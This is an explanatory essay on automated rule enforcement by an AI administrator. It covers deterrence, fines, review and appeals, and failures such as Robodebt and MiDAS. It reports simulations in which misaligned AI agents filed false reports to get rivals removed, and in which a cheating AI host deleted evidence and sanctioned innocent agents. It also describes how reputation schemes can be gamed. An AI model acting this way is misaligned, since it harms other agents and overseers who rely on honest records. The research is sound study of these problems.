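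Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their conceptual scheme, arguing that a toy version would have taught them no more than analysis did. They assume the institution makes no mistakes, so they leave appeals for later work, and they leave out whistleblowers. The scheme also assigns each violation exactly one type, although a member could sincerely object to the rule and also want the extra half hour.

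When violations are spreading, a bigger problem is that the scheme sorts them one at a time. It makes sense to keep a speed limit after one driver breaks it in a medical emergency. But if 80 members a week had a valid justification for overrunning, the problem would probably be the rule. The AI should therefore count the exceptions it grants and group them by reason. It should also expect its record of protests to understate how many people object, because the scheme records a member who quietly overruns for the same reason as the protester as a direct violator.

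### Can an AI check the reasons people give?

At a minimum, Slavkovik and colleagues would require a reason to be relevant to the violation, to fit the person's account of what happened and not to contradict reliable evidence. A good lie meets all three requirements, and anyone can now get a chatbot to write one. So the AI should try to check the reason against something the member doesn't control, such as the machine's fault log or the time the previous member left. Some true reasons, such as having felt faint, can't be checked this way.

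The AI can sometimes work out how many claims could be true even when it can't check each one. If the fault log lists 5 jams in a week, each affecting one session, and 50 members blame a jam that week, at least 45 of them are wrong. The AI still can't identify which 45, but it can conclude that accepting every such claim has let members get around the rule.

Spot checks are another option, but they need a penalty for lying. Suppose the owner can fully investigate one excuse in four. A member who admits to overrunning pays $20, while one who makes up an excuse has a 75% chance of paying nothing. The penalty for a false excuse would have to be over $80 before lying cost more on average than admitting it. If investigations are sometimes wrong, an honest member with poor evidence risks the larger penalty for telling the truth. That member may prefer to pay the $20 and say nothing, and the AI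 would then lose the information it was looking for.

### When the governed report each other

An administrator without good sensors may depend on reports from those it governs, and these can be false. In the workshop, a member might report a rival to free up a popular Saturday slot. Ye and Steinhardt studied this with AI agents in three simulations: marketing products on social media, running competing chatbots, and fishing a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. Some had been trained on unrelated bad material, such as harmful advice and insecure code, and others were prompted to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system. Any agent could report another, and the sanction was removal.

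When every report led to immediate removal, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, so those environments lost well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the lake environment, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately. Overfishing by others reduced its own catch, so it gained from reporting the real offenders, whereas a marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed. An administrator should therefore ask what a reporter stands to gain, as well as how honest it seems.

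Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports, scoring each by how well it removed violators while sparing everyone else. A score of 1 meant a method did no better than removing agents at random. The comparison covered 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of misaligned agent.

| Method | How it treats a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
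| Naive | Removes whoever is reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Has a small AI model check the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | Checks it, and removes the reporter if it fails | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Gives more weight to reporters with a good record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Does the same, but each further false report costs the reporter more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The last two methods give each reporter a reputation between 0 and 1. Reports against an agent add up according to the reputations of those who made them, and the small model checks the case once the total reaches a threshold. The formula for reputation is

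reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

where v is the number of the agent's reports that proved valid. A newcomer starts at 2/3, or 0.67. The methods differ in the penalty for f false reports. RepVote uses f itself, so valid and false reports have equal weight. EscRepVote uses k × (1 + 2 + … + f), with k normally set to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

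If valid and false reports had equal weight, an agent with three of each would have a reputation of 5/9, or about 0.56, which is not much below a newcomer's. Its reputation would be 5/15, or 0.33, if every false report counted three times, and 5/24, or 0.21, with escalating penalties.

Escalating penalties make it hard to hide false reports among true ones. With equal weights, an agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false and still have a newcomer's reputation. Triple weights cut this to 42, and escalating penalties cut it to 9. The simulations mostly supported this. EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 settings and came first or second among all five methods in 11. Backfire was excellent against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but in one setting it did worse than chance, partly because it removed well-behaved agents for honest mistakes.

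These results support checking reports and tracking who makes false ones, but they are weaker support for using the same formula on people. In the simulations, half the population was misaligned, each run lasted only 15 rounds, and an AI judge decided who had really broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test whether an attacker could learn to fool the small model that checks reports.

Over a longer period, escalating penalties would also silence honest people. A workshop member who made 100 reports over several years and was right about 90 of them would have a reputation of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 of a newcomer whose only report was false. If all reports had equal weight, the same member would have a reputation of 0.89. An administrator of people could let old mistakes expire, but that would also let patient liars recover their reputations.

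## Does strict enforcement stop the spread?

Suppose the workshop AI has confirmed that the overruns are real, that the machines work, and that about 100 members stay late each week because they would rather finish a job than stop. Strict enforcement is the obvious policy for these members. Whether it works depends on how likely a fine is, how large it is, and how much a member gains by staying late.

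### The deterrence condition

The standard theory comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other, which people make when they expect to be better off than if they had used their time differently. If p is the chance of a sanction, f is its size and Y is what the person has if they get away with it, the value they can expect from the offence is

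p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much a sum of money is worth to them. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, this comes to Y − pf. A sanction therefore deters that person only if

p × f > gain

Fines meet the deterrence condition when the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The workshop's fines currently fail it because the expected fine is $5 and the gain is $8. The AI could meet it by raising the chance of a fine above 40% or the fine itself above $32.

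By this arithmetic, a guaranteed $9 fine, a one-in-four chance of a $36 fine and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $900 fine all deter equally. An authority that has to pay for detection will be tempted by the $900 fine, because it only needs to catch one offender in a hundred. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them harshly. The workshop AI has less reason to punish a few people harshly, because it can detect violations with little effort, even if reviewing them takes more. A mistaken $900 fine also does a hundred times as much damage as a mistaken $9 one.

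Becker aimed to minimise the total of the harm from offences, the expense of catching people and the cost of punishing them. He therefore did not recommend deterring every offence, because past some point preventing one more overrun costs more than the harm it would do.

### Certainty and severity

People don't respond equally to the two halves of the condition. In *Deterrence*, Nagin singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, and their results differ widely.

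| Threat | Effect |
|---|---|
| A short spell in jail for not paying a court-ordered fine | Substantial: many more people paid |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Arrests about 20% lower among people with two |
| Much longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Moving from juvenile to adult courts at 18, in Florida | Very small and statistically indistinguishable from zero |
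| Moving to adult courts, in a national survey of young men | They thought jail more likely, but there was no convincing change in their behaviour |

Nagin concludes that a modest penalty can deter much better than none, but that making an already heavy penalty heavier adds little deterrence. Even in California, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

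Becker's theory can explain why certainty would matter more than severity, but only by assuming that offenders enjoy taking risks. Someone who dislikes risk would fear a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $900 more than a certain loss of $9. Nagin has a more natural explanation: getting caught is unpleasant apart from the punishment, for example because friends and family disapprove. Suppose that being caught staying late embarrasses a member as much as losing $5 would. With a 25% chance of a $20 fine, the expected cost of staying late is then $6.25. Doubling the fine raises this to $11.25, but doubling the chance raises it to $12.50, because a member who is caught more often is also embarrassed more often.

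This finding gives less support to automatic fines than it seems to. The chance of a sanction depends on the chances that someone detects the violation, pursues it, and imposes a penalty. Nagin points out that almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns detection, and that it doesn't show whether mandatory prison sentences for people already caught deter anyone. The workshop log already catches every overrun, so the AI can only raise the chance that a fine follows, which research on policing hardly covers. The court-fine experiment is the closest match, since the authorities knew who hadn't paid and the threat was immediate and credible. Its result is encouraging, but the people in it faced jail, a much harsher penalty than a $20 fine.

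Much of the evidence on detection also concerns police who deter people by being visible. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, changed less. Nagin calls police in this role sentinels, and thinks they deter more crime than officers who make arrests after a crime. The workshop equivalent would be a message ten minutes before the end of a slot, reminding the member that the log records finishing times. It would take almost no effort and, unlike a fine, would reach people before they broke the rule.

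There is less evidence on minor offences. In 2001, riots followed a police shooting in Cincinnati. Officers then made fewer arrests for misdemeanours, and a study that Nagin cites found that crime rose substantially. This fits the view that relaxing enforcement of small rules is dangerous. But the same events gave many residents a new reason to distrust the police, so the fall in arrests may not fully explain the rise in crime.

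### Concentrating on a few at a time

An administrator that can't act on every violation can still do so in one place. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections generated half of all calls to the police. Researchers there chose some of these "hot spots" at random and roughly doubled police patrols in them. Total crime calls fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. Nagin also cites a review of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. Crime did not simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some of the studies it fell there as well.

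Mark Kleiman, whose classroom example showed how the same group can settle into good or bad behaviour, argued for concentrating enforcement in a similar way. The workshop AI could draw lots to divide the 400 members into four groups of 100, each with about 25 people who stay late on purpose and 5 who overrun by accident. In the first week, the AI announces that everyone in the first group who overruns will pay the $20 fine. The threat is credible because the owner can review 30 cases a week, which is enough even if all 30 people overrun. The 25 then have no reason to stay late, and the group's overruns drop to 5. That leaves 25 reviews for the second group the following week, and so on.

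| Group | Reviews left for it | Overruns if nobody changes | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 100% | $20.00 |
| Second | 25 | 30 | 83% | $16.67 |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 67% | $13.33 |
| Fourth | 15 | 30 | 50% | $10.00 |

The expected fine exceeds $8 every time. After four weeks, overruns are back to 20 a week, without more reviews or a higher fine.

The plan fails if members don't know which group they are in, because a threat can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. It is also unfair for a few weeks, because members in the first group are punished for something that members in the fourth usually get away with. Drawing lots to decide the order makes it a little fairer. Starting with the machine that has the longest queue might be easier to defend, because overruns do the most harm there.

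Police have tried a version of this, known as focused deterrence. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called in members of violent youth gangs and warned them that any serious violence would lead to "pulling every lever" against the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated offences such as drug dealing. Many other cities copied it. Early results looked very strong, but later evaluations in High Point, North Carolina, found much smaller effects, and it is hard to tell which measures caused them. An AI administrator should copy the advance warning and leave out the rest. If the workshop AI fined people for their friends' overruns, or searched their records for other things to charge them with, it would be over-enforcing even if the overruns stopped.

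### Swift and certain penalties on probation

Probation provides the most direct test of moderate but dependable sanctions. Offenders on probation live in the community and must obey conditions such as staying off drugs. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers a warning hearing, tested them for drugs and quickly imposed a modest penalty for every violation. According to the Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation*, the programme's impressive success led to imitations across the United States and then a large federal trial.

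The HOPE trial randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers at four sites to either HOPE or ordinary probation. In *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) report that the two groups had largely similar numbers of arrests, but that courts at two of the sites revoked probation for more people in the HOPE group. A separate randomised trial in Delaware had found much the same for arrests. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), found no overall reduction in arrests, revocations or new convictions, and HOPE's median cost over six months was significantly higher. It judged that the sites had carried out the programme well, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain these results.

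The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* advises sites to consider what HOPE would add to their existing probation practice, but doesn't conclude that nobody should run such programmes. The comparison group was also under supervision, so the trial shows only that more dependable sanctions added little to the sanctions people already faced. The main outcomes were also much broader than missed appointments. A probationer could start obeying the conditions and still be arrested for something else. The results therefore give strong reason to doubt that dependable fines would make members more law-abiding in general, and weaker reason to doubt that they would reduce overruns. The extra revocations are more worrying for an AI administrator, because people who can't or won't comply run up penalties much faster when the authority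 responds to every violation.

### When a fine makes things worse

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is supposed to stop. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents sometimes came late. After counting late pickups for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, which was added to their monthly bill. Twelve weeks later, the centres removed the fine without explanation.

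| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Teachers were certain to notice late parents because they were there at pickup, but the fine was small. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who was half an hour late paid about the going rate. The deterrence condition alone can explain why such a fine failed to stop people from being late, but not why lateness doubled.

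Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents believed before the fine. The contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness, so parents could imagine that their child might lose the place if they were late repeatedly. For example, a parent who saw a 1% chance of losing something worth $500 faced an expected cost of $5 for each late pickup. The fine then led parents to think that $2.70 was the worst that could happen. When it ended, they still had no reason to fear anything worse. Another reading, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy with a clear conscience.

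The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein thought this famous result had spread with too little scrutiny. In comments quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and said he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with another ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness and letting Rubinstein phone the managers. Lateness again rose when the fine began, and rose further when it ended. The increase was largest in families that had already been late more often. This makes careless record-keeping a less likely explanation, although the same researchers ran both studies with almost the same design.

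A fine for late pickups worked much better in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began. The town designed the fine with a working group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features, but the town introduced them together, and the main comparison is between one year and the next. Lateness was also rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups, compared with about 5% in Haifa.

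The possibility of exclusion is probably important because it meant parents could not treat the fine as the full price. Before the workshop AI introduces fines, it should find out what keeps the other 280 members punctual. If they leave on time because somebody is waiting for the machine, a $5 fine could persuade some of them that paying $5 makes it acceptable to stay. A $20 fine is less likely to have this effect, as most members gain much less than $20 by staying. In either case, the AI should say what the fine is for and avoid implying that people who pay it may overrun as often as they like.

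### Punishing and blocking AI agents

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town of ten AI agents, each of which took one turn every game hour. Anchor, the agent behind most of the crime, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict".

The first study consisted of 21 runs, each lasting three game days. In three runs, the software refused every crime, so none occurred, although agents made 87 attempts. Merely recording every action made no meaningful difference compared with having no enforcement. In other runs, agents were allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, they used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching, so blocking one harmful act can lead to another. One of the three crime-free towns still collapsed because most of its agents ran out of energy and died.

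The second study added punishment. Agents could report crimes at the police station, and if a report was proven, the offender lost points in a score called Influence, which determined how much an agent earned from work. In one condition, the chance of proving a report matched the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action. In another, the record of every action made proof certain. The table shows totals across five runs of each condition.

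| | No enforcement | Punishment, uncertain proof | Punishment, certain proof | Crimes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Crimes reported | 3 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Reports proven | 0 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported | 0 | 28 | 33 | 0 |

Total crime was higher when the town had punishments, but the increase came entirely from Anchor, which committed about 250 crimes instead of 152. The other nine agents committed less than half as many as they did without punishments (second row). Anchor's profile included an instruction to seek conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Results also varied widely between runs. When proof was certain, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123, so the increase in the total may be chance.

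This was a poor test of deterrence, because agents had to walk to the police station to report anything and rarely did. In the third study they could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. Agents committed 154 crimes over five runs when proof was uncertain and 118 when it was certain. Agents other than Anchor committed 28 of the 154 and 11 of the 118. But the researchers had also told agents in the certain-proof condition that reported crimes were always proven, so the improvement may have come from the announcement instead of the proof. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so most of the returns to crime within a game hour of punishment were Anchor's.

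Hyland-Wood and colleagues did a rough calculation that shows why crime continued to pay. An intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a proven report cost 210. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so with certain proof the expected cost was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

Under uncertain proof, only 48.6% of reports of intimidation would succeed, which cut the expected cost to about 34. The expected cost was below 80 under both systems, so neither met the deterrence condition. To meet it, agents would have had to report just over 38% of crimes even with certain proof, and about 78% with uncertain proof.

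But meeting the condition might not have stopped Anchor. In the second study, the researchers also ran some towns where Influence had no effects, and crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. If agents barely responded to what they gained from crime, we have little reason to expect them to respond to what they lost. So we can't tell whether punishment failed because it was too weak or because the main offender was following a script.

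### Why people are different

Anchor's indifference is poor evidence about how people would react to fines. Losing points doesn't matter to an agent unless its prompt makes it matter. Anchor's profile never changed, so its goal was the same after fifty sanctions. A workshop member who pays a $20 fine can't spend that money on timber. The member will also remember the fine next week, may be embarrassed by it, and can decide that finishing a shelf isn't worth the trouble.

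Nagin and co-authors found that imprisonment, compared with milder sanctions such as probation, either has no effect on later offending or makes it slightly more likely. But counts of reoffending leave out the people who never committed a crime because the threat of prison deterred them. For the same reason, the workshop AI should judge its fines by how many members who had never been fined still left on time, as well as by whether fined members overran again.

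The results for refusing crimes are easier to apply to people, because software that refuses an action does so whatever the person wants. The workshop AI can refuse a booking, though it can't stop someone from sanding a table. The results for punishment are less certain because they come from one model and only five runs in most conditions. A town with several ordinary offenders and no Anchor might have responded to punishment differently.

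### When the enforcer is dishonest

The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform. The host's software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In five runs with an honest host, there were no crimes. In another five, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence, and filed false reports against agents from the other two organisations.

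Anchor, which belonged to the host, committed 71 crimes, more than half of them against agents of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about these crimes but upheld all 55 of its own false reports, sanctioning an innocent agent each time. Its rules still worked against everyone else, since the other organisations' agents committed no crimes.

The victims did little to protect themselves. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. The victims did keep reporting, with 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop once their reports had no effect. People would probably have noticed sooner, and might have left if they had somewhere else to go.

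When each organisation could check the record for itself, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions. An honest host had achieved the same result without these checks, so the other organisations could not have learned from a week without crime whether they needed them. Members of a workshop are in a similar position if an AI controls the log, decides the fines and reports its own results. The owner should at least keep a copy of the log that the AI can't edit, and let members see their own entries.

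## What harm does over-enforcement do, and do human review and appeals prevent it?

An honest administrator can still over-enforce by sanctioning people who did nothing wrong, or by sanctioning too heavily or too often. In the workshop, a wrongful $20 fine would be an annoyance. Governments have used automated systems to take far larger sums from people with very little money, and to label tens of thousands of them frauds.

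### Why automated enforcement tends to excess

Automation reduces the work needed for each extra case. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australian welfare staff used to calculate about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the Robodebt scheme produced 20,000 a week. An agency whose staff can handle only 20,000 cases a year has a reason to drop the weak ones, but an agency that automates 52 times as many may never look at them.

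Human enforcers also leave some slack, for example by ignoring a driver who is slightly over the speed limit. Programmers have to decide in advance how much slack to leave, and they choose very different amounts. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a car's recorded speeds from an hour-long commute. Each wrote a program to issue tickets. Some programs issued none, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The results still varied, though less, among programmers who had a legally reviewed specification.

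A speed limit doesn't specify whether five minutes of speeding is one violation or many. The workshop AI would face the same question if it logged each machine once a minute, because a ten-minute overrun could bring one fine or ten. A programmer who gets this wrong affects everyone the system governs, rather than the one driver affected by a police officer's mistake.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt checked these reports against tax records, which covered longer periods. The software calculated a person's average fortnightly income from the tax records and compared it with what the person had reported, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

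Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and spent the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and count A$500 as hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation worked only for people with a steady income, which people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have.

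The person then had to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who didn't explain it owed a debt. The letters gave no basis for the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes, so people could hardly tell what to dispute. The government collected by cutting later benefits and taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. (Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people.) A proper recalculation showed that some of these people owed at least as much as the government had taken, but the government had no legal basis for demanding money from anyone based on an average alone.

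Officials had several warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, a department's lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Tribunals then rejected averaged debts in hundreds of cases, but the department neither appealed these rulings nor stopped averaging.

The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. By 2023 the scheme had cost it about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The settlement that the court approved in June 2026 adds as much as A$548.5 million. The judge accepted that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented, and the settlement therefore covers people close to the dead who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

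### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake, but it led to a much worse accusation. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while earning wages. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the software spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. A person who had worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the rest therefore appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

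According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. It treated anyone who didn't answer within 10 or 14 days as guilty of intentional fraud by default. It did the same to anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as the reason they had believed they were entitled to benefits, even if they had just denied giving false information on purpose. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the software reviewed claims from the previous six years, sent emails that didn't mention fraud, and kept mailing letters to addresses where earlier ones had been returned as undeliverable.

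The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance had probably been protecting people. In a first review, Michigan found that 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings (93%) were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In the final review, the state examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and overturned 43,928 (70%), according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

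The software was wrong about overpayments less often than these rates suggest. In most of the overturned cases, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS couldn't assess intent, yet it made findings about intent and multiplied people's debts based on them. An administrator that can detect a violation but can't tell whether it was deliberate should recover the overpayment without adding a penalty.

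The state agreed to refund $20.8 million. Its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and MIRS links that growth to MiDAS. An agency has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes when it keeps the penalties.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came from a harsh rule as well as from software. The tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. During the 2010s, it often demanded the whole allowance back when parents made a small error, such as failing to prove they had paid their full share of the costs. Families could owe tens of thousands of euros. The authority also selected claims for closer checks using a risk-scoring model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

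A parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's 70%, because many of the decisions followed the rule as officials and judges then understood it. More accurate software would have helped parents who were wrongly suspected, but not a parent who lost €30,000 because a receipt really was missing.

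Humans took part at every stage. Officials handled the cases, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. Carney cites research that attributes similar failures in several countries to secrecy about how systems work, complicated rules, political pressure to be strict with claimants, and a lack of legal aid.

### Fewer wrongful removals at Meta

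In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had been removing millions of posts a day in the previous month, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. At one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistaken removals a day. Meta then relaxed its automated enforcement, limiting automatic scanning mainly to illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. For milder violations, it would wait for users to report a post. It also raised the level of confidence required for its software to remove anything.

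Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the increases partly to people sharing more such posts, so the new policy may not have caused all of the increases.

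These are Meta's own measurements, and the company had an interest in showing that its new policy worked. Still, they suggest that Meta could have avoided many wrongful removals with a fairly small increase in under-enforcement. But even a rise in bullying of about 0.01 percentage points is harder to accept for the person being bullied than for someone who never sees the posts.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

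The usual remedy is to have a person check the machine's decisions. Michigan's MiDAS cases offer an unusual chance to see what this achieves, because staff had handled only some of them.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may have improved the decisions, but cases were not assigned to them at random, so they may have received stronger ones. Even if the investigators caused the whole difference, more than two in five of their findings were wrong.

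Part of the explanation is that staff could decide cases by following the same logic trees as the software, which would lead them to repeat its mistakes. An earlier release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers the first 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. Of the findings that the agency reversed, 72% had rested on averaged wages. Another 15% were reversed after the agency reached the person and learned something new, though it could have tried to contact them before accusing them.

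Reviewers do better when they have information the machine lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They hadn't been told which scores were faulty, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

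It is also unclear whether people trust machines more than they trust each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms. Someone who defers equally to algorithms and experts can still approve a bad recommendation from either.

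Workload also affects whether review works. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each Robodebt debt, 20,000 debts a week would take 5,000 hours, or about 125 full-time reviewers. An operator that automated enforcement to save on staff will be tempted to hire far fewer and let them approve cases without checking them properly. The workshop owner could test their own reviewing by having someone add ten cases of members known to be innocent to the queue. If the owner approves fines for eight of them, the review is catching few mistakes.

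### Who appeals?

Appeals are supposed to catch what reviewers miss, and people who appeal automated decisions often win. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Australia's Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

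But very few people get that far. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached an external tribunal. The Royal Commission's 545 cases imply a slightly higher rate, but still less than one in 1,000. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The state later overturned 70% of the remaining findings, so an operator would have been wrong to take those people's silence as a sign that it had judged them correctly.

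Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, blames several obstacles. Before people could go to a tribunal, they had to go through two internal reviews, which could be slow and exhausting. They also needed formal decisions, which the department avoided making. When the department lost, it didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public.

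Appeal rights can look much better on paper than in practice. Michigan's law offered a reconsideration by the agency, a hearing before a judge, a rehearing, an appeal to a commission and finally the state courts. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court cited these protections in 2023 when it granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. The four people still suing had received notices before they lost any money, and the court held that no clearly established law made such a procedure inadequate.

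Appeals may correct few mistakes if few people use them. In the earlier workshop example, an imperfect sensor led the AI to flag 14 innocent members a week. Suppose the owner's review stops half of those fines, one in ten of the members still fined appeals, and 80% of appeals succeed. The review prevents seven wrongful fines a week, appeals reverse about one every two weeks, and more than six a week still stand. Halving the sensor's false alarms would prevent far more wrongful fines than making every appeal succeed.

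An appeal can achieve much more if the operator treats it as a test of the whole system. If one member proves that the log's clock was ten minutes fast, the AI can find everyone it fined through the same fault and refund them that day, whether or not they complained. Software repeats errors consistently, so everyone affected by a known error is unusually easy to find. Robodebt's managers continued the scheme despite having hundreds of rulings to learn from.

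Australia has since tried to make individual rulings have more effect. The leaders of its new tribunal can refer a systemic problem to the department responsible, which then has three months to report what it has done. Carney thinks this is an improvement but points out that nothing guarantees a remedy. The British government refused to redesign its main working-age benefit after rulings about how the benefit allocated irregular earnings, saying that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

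The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended explaining in plain language how automated decisions work and letting independent experts examine the underlying rules. One expert could then find a flaw that thousands of claimants had no way to discover. The Commission also recommended that staff generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The workshop AI would similarly suspend contested fines, and the owner would need enough reviewers to keep up with the disputes.

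### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An operator may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can also demand a clear explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result. Losing a job or a welfare payment would be serious enough to trigger these rules, but a $20 workshop fine might not be.

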